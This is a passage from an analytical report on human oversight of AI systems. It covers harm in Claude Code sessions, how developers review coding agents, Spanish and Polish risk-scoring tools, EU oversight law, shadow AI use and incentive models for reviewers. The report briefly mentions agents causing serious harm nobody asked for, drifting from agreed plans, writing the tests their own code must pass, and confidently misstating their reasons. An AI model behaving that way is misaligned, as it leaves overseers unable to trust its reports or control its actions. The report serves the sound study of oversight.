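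Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. Its safety systems had flagged sessions from May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data, and an AI model graded each one for severity. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This data is closer to ordinary work than the experiment was, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because users chose their own mode and people who keep manual approval may be working on riskier systems. The percentages also cover only sessions that already looked suspicious, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

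### How experienced developers check an agent's work

Developers who don't read the prompts may be checking in some other way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most of the developers used coding agents daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the three researchers also work. The researchers identified four forms of oversight and sorted them by when they happen.

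Before giving the agent a task, developers set limits, for example by listing things it must never delete. They then plan the work with it, splitting a large job into pieces small enough to test. While the agent runs, they can watch its log and stop it. Afterwards, they review its output.

The interviewees put a lot of effort into planning but almost none into watching the agent work. Most never looked at its account of its reasoning during the task. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Planning together gave the developers a way to avoid problems later, which fits the high rejection rate for plans in Anthropic's data.

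Review afterwards was the form they discussed most, and they found it hard. Reading someone else's code is slower than reading your own, and agents write a great deal of it. Each time a developer asked for a correction, the agent might change other parts of the program as well, so the whole thing needed reading again. One interviewee still read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly what the code did. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that nobody would use after the demonstration. Between these extremes, the researchers found four shortcuts:

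- **Reading the plan instead of the code.** If the plan is good, developers assume that the agent followed it. One didn't care what the agent did in between. The shortcut fails when the agent departs from the plan, and several interviewees complained that agents did go off on tangents.
- **Relying on tests.** If the program passes its tests, developers take the code to be correct. This can only be as good as the tests, and in some cases the agent had written those too.
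- **Skimming.** Developers glance at summaries, lists of changed files or the agent's explanations and look for anything odd. An omission from the summary is easy to miss.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** A developer who doesn't know a programming language or a software library accepts what the agent says about it. One had released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

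Dhanorkar and colleagues call these "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". They argue that agents produce more than anyone can read in full, so complete awareness is an unrealistic standard and people will settle for supervision that is good enough. The useful question is then which shortcuts deserve support and which are too risky. Their argument is close to Hollnagel's view that people are only as thorough as the situation allows.

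In a footnote, the researchers explain that one of them first saw the habits as risky shortcuts and another saw them as ways of coping. They settled the disagreement by going back to the interviews to see why people used the habits. But a developer can have a good reason for skipping a check and still miss an error, so these reasons don't show whether the shortcuts work. The study didn't count errors, so there is no measure of how many developers caught with any of the four habits.

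In three of the shortcuts, the developer relies partly on the agent's own account of its work. The agent helps write the plan, writes the summary, and may write the tests. One interviewee estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and sounded confident regardless. The fourth shortcut is the hardest to defend because people trust the agent most where they are least able to notice a mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe it as a sign of automation bias. One developer gave two different agents the same task and trusted the answer more if they agreed. That would help catch random mistakes, but it would help much less with an error that both agents had learned from similar training data.

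Calling these habits "necessary" is therefore accurate for some and too generous for others. One interviewee proposed that people write or review every test and take full responsibility for it, while the agent regenerates the code any number of times. People would then be judging tests, which are shorter and easier to assess than the code, and the tests could catch the failures that matter if somebody has thought of them. A reviewer who approves the code after glancing at a summary would catch those failures only by luck.

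The interviewees were experienced people at well-funded companies, and they mostly gave agents small jobs. Anthropic now promotes Claude Code for tasks that run unattended for hours. A developer who comes back to a night's worth of changes has more to review and so more reason to take the shortcuts.

### Agreement rates in public agencies

A public official's approval of a score about a person can decide what help that person gets. In Spain, police use a program called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report abuse by a partner. An officer asks the woman questions and enters her answers, and VioGén calculates a level of risk from none to extreme. At the lowest levels, officers check on her discreetly from time to time, and at the highest she gets an alarm button and much closer protection.

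Officers may depart from the score, but reports on VioGén agree that they keep it in about 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by a Spanish foundation, gives that figure and concludes that the decision is in effect left to an algorithm. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) attributes the same figure to officials. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces it to a 2014 study. The officials may have had newer data, or the reports may all be repeating one old measurement. Either way, the figure is weak evidence of what officers do now, especially since The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025.

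The 95% could also include cases in which the officer disagreed with the program. According to AlgorithmWatch, officers can raise a score by hand, but an officer who thinks a woman is in more danger than the program indicates could instead adjust the answers until the score rises. The log would then show the officer agreeing with the program. Christin found that American court staff have adjusted risk questionnaires in this way.

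A wrong low score can have terrible consequences. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. Judges reviewed 98 of these killings, and the newspaper found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. Interior ministry figures show that about 8% of women scored as negligible risk and 14% of those scored as low risk reported further harm.

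Taken together, the 95% and the 55 deaths don't establish that officers accepted fatally wrong scores without scrutiny. The review began with women who had died, and without the share of all cases at each level, nobody can tell how well the scores separated safe women from endangered ones. The figures also don't show what each officer knew when accepting the score. A fairer test would take cases where the police file already contained a warning sign that the program had missed, and count how often an officer raised the score.

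From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, front-line staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the program gave each answer between 0 and 8 points. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that the interview looked like a conversation but the answers were fixed. For example, staff had to choose a person's main obstacle to finding work from a list of 22. The program put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, where they had less chance of getting assistance.

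In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. An agreement rate doesn't show this dissatisfaction, because a clerk who thinks the profile is useless but leaves it in place makes the same entry as one who thinks it is correct. Automation bias is a poor explanation for the first clerk's decision, because that clerk doesn't particularly trust the system. The clerk may have people waiting and get no reward for changing the profile.

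Some of the problems were also beyond the clerks' control. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, traced discrepancies between Polish law and the algorithm to decisions people made behind the scenes during its development. A conscientious clerk might have noticed that a single mother was in the wrong profile, but could not have discovered from one case that the scoring rule departed from the statute. Correcting individual profiles would also have left the rule in place.

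### What European law expects of reviewers

European Union law relies heavily on people like these clerks and officers. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has special rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, policing and public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, requires that people can oversee such systems effectively while they are in use. The company supplying the system has to enable reviewers to:

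- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also normally keep logs under its control for at least six months.

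These rules do not apply to high-risk systems yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late technical standards and unprepared national authorities among the reasons for the delay.

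The list in Article 14 describes a capable, alert person, but the experiment with Claude Code gives reason to doubt that reviewers stay capable and alert through a working day. Telling them about automation bias is a sensible start, but it probably isn't enough. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which is a stronger prompt to pay attention than a paragraph in a training course, and most of them still approved the dangerous command. A demanding regulator might read "necessary support" to mean enough time per case, but the text sets no minimum time and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

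Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, which come with safeguards. An organisation that puts a person at the end of the process can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated and that the article therefore doesn't apply. It also spends less on the review if that person does very little, which gives it a reason to keep the review minimal.

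Guidelines from European data protection authorities, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), state that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, adds that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The consultation document acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful.

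The definition is harder to apply when the quality of review declines over time. An organisation may appoint capable reviewers in good faith, only for them to check less and less carefully over the following year, without anybody having fabricated anything. By the guidelines' standard the review would then be a token gesture, but the job description and training records would look the same as when the reviewers were checking properly.

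The wording of Article 22 may also change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including a rewrite of Article 22. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks the amendments. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft*, by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft from the member states appeared to have dropped that rewrite.

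### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks laws of this kind can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. He argues from evidence that people can't reliably provide this oversight. If they can't, requiring it offers false reassurance. An agency that might otherwise have to defend a flawed or controversial algorithm can answer that a person always makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame, although the agency chose the algorithm and the vendor built it.

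This is decoupling, and it harms both the person with the wrong score, whom the review does little to protect, and the reviewer, who takes responsibility for errors that the job leaves no time to find. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through, according to *Green* (Hindi, 2025), a university news item on his remarks.

Green's premise is too strong as a general rule. Allegheny's screeners and Pennsylvania's judges did not simply approve what their tools produced. But both groups could reach a judgement without the tool, and the premise fits much better where reviewers see little beyond the AI's output and have a long queue.

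Defenders of human oversight could blame poor working conditions, which organisations can fix, and this argument has some support. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises an example from a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Advisers in the example had the authority to override a system's classifications but often couldn't use it, because they had excessive workloads, insufficient training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation. More staff and clearer rules might well have helped them. Those changes would do less for a reviewer who has just seen a thousand correct outputs, because that person's attention fails even when there is plenty of time.

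Green wants to put the burden of proof on the institution, in two stages, rather than remove the human and let the algorithm decide. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. This would be slow, and an agency good at paperwork could reduce the justification to a document that nobody reads. Still, it would require something that Articles 14 and 26 do not. Before any officer relied on a score from a tool like VioGén, the police force would have to show that officers with a normal caseload notice when the score is wrong.

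## Unapproved AI tools and hidden use

Shane Lee's script was unofficial, but it fed a chatbot that his university had chosen. Many employees use their own AI tools instead. This tends to start on an ordinary busy day. For example, a report is due by five, and the company has no approved chatbot or has one that can't open the file. The employee already has ChatGPT on a private phone and uses it to finish on time, and nobody asks how. The next report is easier because the employee now knows that this works.

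Survey answers fit this account fairly well. In PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), 89% of those who had used AI for work had started using a tool there after using it in their private lives. In the same survey, 44% reported using AI to get around the limitations of approved tools. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* describes a May 2026 survey in which 41% of workers had received no AI tools, training or guidance from their employers.

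Fortune (2025) reported a much-quoted finding from an MIT study that only 40% of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, while employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal tools. The 90% is a share of companies, not of employees. The study drew on interviews at 52 organisations and answers from 153 senior leaders, who may not know which tools their staff use.

### Breaking the rules and hiding the help

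Shadow AI means using AI tools for work without the employer's approval, or using approved tools in forbidden ways. Hiding that AI helped produce a piece of work is a different behaviour, and people who do it may not have broken any rule.

In the invented clinic, one physician records consultations with an app on a private phone, which is an unapproved tool. A second asks the approved scribe for a diagnosis, although the clinic allows it only for notes, and so uses an approved tool in a forbidden way. A third has the scribe draft a letter to a patient, as the policy permits, but lets everyone believe that writing it took half an hour. Buying a better scribe might persuade the first physician to stop using the phone app. It would not change what the third does, because that physician already has a good tool and hides its use for other reasons.

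### How many people do it

The largest survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covers more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries. KPMG sells advice on AI, but the university's researchers led the design, data collection and analysis. Among employees who used AI at work, 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies, 48% had uploaded company information to a public tool, and 61% had avoided revealing that they had used AI. More than half had used a tool without knowing whether it was allowed.

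These figures count everyone who didn't answer "never". Of the 44%, 13 points come from people who answered "rarely", so 31% broke a policy sometimes or more often. The figures also exclude the 27% of employees who never used AI on purpose. If everyone else answered the question, about a third of all employees had broken an AI policy at least once, and under a quarter had done so more than rarely.

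Those answers date from around the end of 2024, and AI use has grown since. Figures in later surveys range from a fifth to three-quarters of workers. These include surveys by PagerDuty, the computer maker Lenovo, the careers site Resume Now (May 2026) and the cybersecurity publication Cybernews. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* covers the Lenovo survey, and Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites the Cybernews survey.

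| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | Ever used AI in ways that break policy | 44% |
| PagerDuty, April 2026 | Office staff who have used AI for work, at firms with revenue of $500 million or more, 4 countries | Ever used a tool they believed was not allowed | 66% |
| Lenovo, in Help Net Security | 6,000 employees of large organisations | Use AI outside the IT department's control | 20% to 33% |
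| Resume Now, in Human Resources Director | 1,020 employees | Used AI tools they had found themselves | 76% |
| Cybernews, in Journal of Accountancy | Over 1,000 US employees | Use tools the company has not formally approved | 59% |

Much of the spread in these figures comes from the surveys' wording. A worker who uses ChatGPT at a company that has no AI policy and doesn't mind counts toward Resume Now's 76% and probably Cybernews's 59%, but not PagerDuty's 66%, which includes only workers who believed the tool was forbidden. None of the five surveys separately measures the forbidden use of approved tools, so there is no good estimate of it.

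The surveys' sponsors also sell remedies for the problem, which gives them a reason to choose broad questions and publish the largest number. Lenovo sells workplace computers and IT services. PagerDuty sells software for running companies' IT operations, including AI agents. Its survey report gives the 66% as a share of people who have used AI for work, but in the press release PagerDuty (2026) changed this to two-thirds of "office professionals", and its technology chief recommended moving staff to "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale". Figures from such sponsors are better read as upper limits than as midpoints.

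In PagerDuty's own results, 48% of the people who had used forbidden tools said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning. This also seems at odds with the idea that such use is invisible. Either large companies catch far more of it than the word "shadow" suggests, or some respondents answered carelessly.

A company with no data of its own can reasonably start by guessing that a third of all its employees have knowingly broken an AI rule at least once. The guess should be higher at a large firm where nearly everyone uses AI.

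### Why people keep quiet

An experiment helps to explain why workers hide their AI use even when their employer encourages it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them, and their performance fell. When workers acted as evaluators themselves, they penalized adopting three more AI recommendations slightly more than giving one wrong answer. Workers who hide their AI use may therefore be expecting the treatment they would give someone else, though their managers may be more lenient.

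*The Fabricated Front* (2026), which draws on interviews and written accounts, finds that workers conceal their AI use from managers, evaluators and clients but discuss it quite openly with peers. An early-years educator deletes the "MANY MANY em-dashes" from AI-written observations of children because they reveal that AI was used. Some consultants on fixed-price contracts share their methods with colleagues but don't tell clients how much time they save, because a client who knew might ask for a lower price. One worker complained that clients all wanted AI used but also wanted text that detection software wouldn't flag.

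Freelancers have an extra reason to hide their use of AI. According to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), their next job depends on public reviews and platform scores, so if a client suspects them, they can lose future work as well as the current contract.

In PagerDuty's survey, 33% of those who used AI for work cited avoiding scrutiny from managers as a reason to hide it, making this one of the top reasons. Restrictive company policies were cited by 30%, so relaxing the rules would remove only some of the motives. Another 29% said they wouldn't hide their AI use at all.

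### Doctors, chatbots and unapproved scribes

Medicine has strict rules about software and patient data, but doctors use unapproved AI anyway. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 357 physicians in December 2023 and January 2024 about how AI was changing their work. While coding the free-text answers, they happened to notice that physicians were describing tools nobody had bought or certified for medical use, mostly ChatGPT on private devices and personal accounts. They restarted the coding to study this use.

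One physician entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results into ChatGPT, without identifying details, and received a list of possible diagnoses. Another used it to summarize complex radiology reports and turned the summaries into letters that patients could understand. Others used it for rare conditions, or wrote in English because it worked better than in Swedish. These uses carry different risks, because a physician can check a plain-language letter against the report in a few minutes, but someone who asks about a rare disease may not know enough to spot a bad suggestion. European law also treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device, which must pass an assessment before clinical use, and ChatGPT had not passed one.

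The study included only physicians who already used AI, so it can't show how common these practices are. It also predates much better models, though that probably matters less for the reasons physicians gave, which were that they had too much administrative work and no approved tool that did the same job.

In England, the main problem has been AI scribes. In June 2025, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer wrote that several scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice" despite failing to meet NHS standards, according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. The letter ordered NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that didn't comply, as HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reported. According to a summary for family doctors by SSLMCS,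 the main conditions were that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least the lowest class of medical device status, and that the provider had to complete a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment before using it.

On 29 July 2026, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) announced new guidance from the medicines regulator, under which some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. A doctor could therefore have broken the device rule in 2025 with software that didn't need device status a year later. The safety and data protection duties remain. Unapproved use was not always dangerous. Some of the 2025 use was a real risk to patients, but some only lacked a certificate that the regulator later decided was unnecessary.

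About a fifth of UK family doctors (GPs) used AI in the first national survey, published in 2024, according to BMJ Group's *Doctors and medical trainees need to be fully informed*. A year later the share was a quarter, and 95% of respondents had no formal training in AI, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025).

Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* gives the most useful breakdown, from 2,108 GPs surveyed with their professional body. It found that 28% used AI: 13% used tools from their practice, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both. So more than half of the GPs who used AI had brought in at least one tool of their own. Some of them were breaking a rule and some were not, because GPs in the focus groups reported that certain local NHS boards forbid all AI while others encourage it. Doctors with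 their own tools weren't naive about the risk, either. Eighty percent of them worried about professional liability, the same share as among doctors using tools their practice had chosen. (Optum UK, a health technology company, helped to fund the focus groups.)

By comparison, TechRadar's *'Patients are ready for this'* reports that 90% of NHS staff use AI at work. The figure comes from an August 2026 survey by Heidi, which sells an AI scribe. The survey is more recent and covers more than GPs, but the threshold for counting someone as a user could explain much of the gap. In a June 2025 Royal College of Physicians survey of 571 hospital doctors and other members, 31% said they used AI in clinical practice at least weekly. Including those who answered "monthly" or "rarely" brings the total to 70%.

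Approval doesn't make a scribe accurate. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports errors that Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, collected from the 27 scribes in use in the English NHS. One scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", and the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. Another recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. The examples aren't sorted into approved and unapproved products. But if a practice knows which scribe wrote a faulty note, it can warn colleagues and check other notes from the same product. The practice may not know there is anything to check if the scribe is an app on one doctor's phone.

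### What the employer loses

The most obvious loss is control of confidential data. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. In PagerDuty's survey, 34% of office staff had entered customer information into public AI tools and 31% had entered financial information. The provider may store this text without ever showing it to anyone, but the employer has no contract governing an employee's personal account and can't have the data deleted.

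IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, also cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, found that organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. IBM sells security services, and companies that lose track of their staff's AI tools have probably lost track of other things too, so shadow AI may explain only part of the extra cost.

Hidden use also leaves gaps in records that are harder to notice. If a physician uses a private chatbot to turn a radiology report into a letter, the chatbot's draft and the instructions that produced it stay in a personal account. The hospital then lacks these records, much like a clinic whose AI scribe discards its original drafts. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) notes that AI features inside ordinary office software also escape oversight, so an employee may be using AI that the IT department doesn't know it has bought.

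Hidden use also keeps employers from learning where their own tools fail. If half a team has moved to a private chatbot because the approved one can't read spreadsheets, the approved tool's log covers only the people who stayed, who may be happy with it. Nobody reports the fault because they would have to explain how they found something better. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study, found that concealment also cut people off from shared knowledge. One participant discovered others' AI use only by seeing it on their screens. Managers may also misjudge who knows what. One worker in *The Fabricated Front* had AI do all the work on a database design, and colleagues now come to that worker for expertise.

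### Whether bans work

The case for a ban is strongest where one mistake can't be undone. For example, Samsung can't retrieve source code from somebody else's server, and a patient can't make a recorded consultation private again. A ban also makes clear what is allowed, which many employees don't know. It is quick to impose, while choosing and testing a good tool can take a year.

The opposing argument is that staff will use AI regardless, and a ban only leads them to hide it. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* makes this argument, though DNV sells security services and would rather companies bought a controlled alternative. Petersson and colleagues reach a similar view from theory. They argue that physicians feel entitled to use their own judgement for each patient and see the benefit at once, while the legal and security risks come later and fall mostly on the hospital. This is plausible, but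 they didn't compare hospitals with and without bans.

In the Melbourne survey, 67% of AI users whose employer had banned generative AI had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public tools, or otherwise broken policy. The figure was 56% among those whose employer had a policy guiding use, and 33% among those whose employer had no policy. The survey report concludes that outright bans may be ineffective.

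A higher rate of uploading company data at companies that ban AI doesn't show that bans increase leaks, because only people who use AI answered the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 employees and no AI policy. Seventy use AI, and a third of them, about 23 people, upload company data. The company then bans AI. The cautious employees stop, but 30 carry on, and two-thirds of those, or 20 people, upload data. The rate among AI users has doubled, but fewer people are leaking data. Companies with more sensitive data are also more likely to ban AI, and employees with no policy to break may not think of what they paste as sensitive.

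The same survey has some evidence that prohibitions deter people. Of the employees who never used AI, 14% said one reason was that it wasn't approved or allowed. That is nearly 4% of all employees, compared with only about 6% who worked under an outright ban on generative AI. The two groups may not overlap much, since "not approved" also describes workplaces that hadn't made a decision, but bans probably deterred some people. In PagerDuty's survey, too, only 39% would rather use AI secretly than risk being told they couldn't.

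Bans on AI don't stop the people with the most to gain from using it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found secret use at companies that prohibited AI altogether. For some participants, AI makes up for software that is slow or impossible to use with a screen reader, and giving it up would mean falling behind sighted colleagues. One senior participant had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' use when the work seemed better for it. The ban is then still official policy, but the team's unofficial procedure is to use AI discreetly, and no one can ask openly whether a particular use is safe.

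Supplying an approved tool reduces unapproved use less than its advocates suggest. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of AI users relied on free public tools and 42% on tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. The approved tool has to be good enough to replace the one people already use, and it has to arrive in time. In June 2025, NHS England told doctors to stop using non-compliant scribes, but its registry of suppliers became available only on 16 January 2026, according to its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. For seven months, doctors who wanted a compliant scribe had to work out which products qualified.

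Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, agree that slow approval keeps shadow AI going, but they warn against rushing tools in without public trust. Their example is the NHS's data platform, run by the American data company Palantir. NHS England credits the platform with shorter discharge delays, but about 60,000 patients withdrew their records in roughly four months of 2026.

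Nobody seems to have measured AI use in the same workforce before and after a ban, except through self-reports. Until someone does, a narrow ban looks easier to justify than a general one. A hospital can forbid doctors from putting patient data into personal accounts, approve an AI scribe for them to use instead, and let them try a public chatbot on invented cases. Doctors then have less reason to hide their AI use, and the hospital has a better chance of learning that its scribe transcribes strong accents poorly.

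## Why rewards for speed reduce checking

A physician with a good approved AI scribe has no reason to hide it, but still has to decide how long to spend checking each draft. Managers can see in the software's log how many notes the physician signed that day, but not how many errors the physician caught, and nobody knows how many errors the drafts contained. Praise, pay and promotion therefore tend to depend on the number of finished cases. Economists worked out in the early 1990s that rewarding the measured part of a job can draw effort away from the parts that aren't measured.

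### Two tasks, one of them measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why most employment contracts specified a fixed wage, when the theory of the time predicted that firms would pay for results wherever they could measure them. They argued that most jobs consist of several tasks, and a bonus for one draws attention away from the others. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects whatever the tests leave out. The same reasoning applies to people who review AI outputs, because rewarding them for speed can draw their attention away from checking.

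Suppose the reviewer puts an amount of effort *s* into getting through cases quickly and an amount *c* into checking them carefully. The employer can count finished cases, which depend on *s* and some luck, but can't observe *c*. Pay consists of a fixed wage *F* plus a bonus at rate *a*, so on average it comes to *F* + *a* × *s*. Effort also has a cost to the reviewer, *C*(*s* + *c*). This depends only on the total, because in the model an hour of checking is exactly as tiring as an hour of rushing. The reviewer chooses *s* and *c* to make the following as large as possible:

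*F* + *a* × *s* − *C*(*s* + *c*)

If the reviewer moves one unit of effort from care to speed, total effort stays the same, so the work is no harder, but pay goes up by *a*. For any *a* above zero, the reviewer gains by continuing to shift effort until *c* reaches zero. A bigger bonus makes the reviewer work harder, but all the extra effort goes into speed.

A reviewer on a flat wage earns the same whether they work quickly or carefully. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are content to work up to some point, say seven hours a day, and need extra pay only to work longer. So the reviewer will work the seven hours and will spend five of them checking if told to.

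Whether flat pay is better depends on how much the employer needs the worker to take care. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a case in which work done with no care is worth nothing, however much of it there is. A bonus for speed then destroys the value of the work, and the best contract is a flat wage, even if the count of cases is perfectly accurate and the worker doesn't mind risk.

So stark a result needs strong assumptions, namely that the two kinds of effort are interchangeable and that the worker gets nothing out of being careful. Most reviewers have a conscience, and some have a professional licence to lose, so care would rarely fall to zero. A more general version of the model allows for this:

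best bonus = (value of extra speed − *k* × value of extra care) ÷ (1 + an allowance for risk)

Here *k* is the amount of care the worker gives up for each extra unit of speed. The allowance for risk grows with the role of luck and the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. Suppose an extra unit of speed is worth 10 to the employer and an extra unit of care is worth 30. If *k* is 0.2, the top line is 10 − 6 = 4, and the bonus should be less than half of what the value of speed alone would justify. If *k* is 0.5, the top line is 10 − 15 = −5, and the employer should penalise speed or, since anyone can work slowly on purpose, pay no bonus.

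*k* can also be negative, when working faster makes it easier to be careful. In the invented clinic, a physician who reads each draft right after the visit is both prompt and accurate, so a reward for signing within the hour might improve both.

The model also assumes that pay rises in a straight line with measured output, and that the worker decides once how to divide the effort instead of adjusting through the month. (Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in earlier work that, under certain conditions, these two simplifications cancel out.) The most important assumption for AI review is that the employer can't measure care. If it can, paying for output becomes much safer, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality closely. The employer can also split the job, so that one person has the easily measured tasks and a strong bonus while another has the rest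 and a flat wage. For AI outputs, that could mean one person clears the queue and another, with no quota, checks.

Their real-world evidence is indirect. For example, managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profits, while franchisees, who also gain if the restaurant becomes more valuable, kept at least 90% of their sales. This pattern in contracts fits the model, but it doesn't show anyone shifting effort from one task to another.

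Even with a flat salary, *a* may not be zero. A manager still rewards speed by looking at handle times before deciding on promotions, or by setting target times as the American health insurer Cigna did for its doctors.

### Goodhart's law

In the two-task model, the count of finished cases stays accurate, but the work it leaves out suffers. In practice, the count often becomes inaccurate too. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

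In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways in which rewarding a measure can defeat its purpose, and all four can affect handle time, the time spent on each case. The simplest is luck, since a manager who rewards the ten fastest reviewers will reward some who happened to draw easy cases. A manager can also push the target too far. Cutting reviews from 20 minutes to 15 may remove wasted effort, but a manager who sees no rise in complaints may go on to cut them to five, at which point people stop reading.

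Setting a target can also confuse cause with effect. Experienced reviewers are often quick because they know where errors tend to be, so speed and accuracy go together in last year's data. But a beginner who is hurried gets faster without gaining that knowledge. Finally, people game targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students the answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating. Similarly, a reviewer can close a hard case and reopen it under a new number. Targets for AI use, such as Amazon's internal leaderboard, create the same incentive.

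Only gaming involves dishonesty. A team can ruin a good measure even when everyone reports their times truthfully, so auditing the timesheets may not reveal the problem.

### A day of 420 minutes

No bonus is needed for checking to suffer, because sometimes the day is simply too short. Take a reviewer with 420 working minutes and 70 cases. A full review takes 15 minutes and a quick acceptance takes 1. If the reviewer does *n* full reviews and accepts everything else quickly, the day has to satisfy

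15*n* + (70 − *n*) ≤ 420

which gives *n* ≤ 25. At most 36% of the cases can get the review that the official design requires for all of them. With 140 cases, the limit falls to 20, or 14%.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 3% of cases, a full review finds half of the wrong outputs, and a quick acceptance finds none. Suppose also that the reviewer cannot tell which cases are risky and so chooses at random which ones to review fully.

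| Cases per day | Most full reviews possible | Share of cases | Wrong outputs per day | Wrong outputs missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 28 | 100% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 70 | 25 | 36% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 140 | 20 | 14% | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Going from 70 cases a day to 140 reduces the number of full reviews by only five, which a manager could easily consider worthwhile. But the number of missed errors more than doubles, mostly because the extra cases contain errors that nobody has time to look for. A reviewer who can tell which cases are risky will miss fewer errors than the table shows, perhaps far fewer. Still, an employer that expects 70 cases a day allows an average of six minutes per case, so it can't also require 15 minutes on each.

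The table gives the most that a conscientious reviewer could do. Whether it is in the reviewer's own interest to do that much is another matter. Measured in the reviewer's time, a check pays if

chance the AI is wrong × chance a check finds it × cost to the reviewer of a missed error > time the check takes

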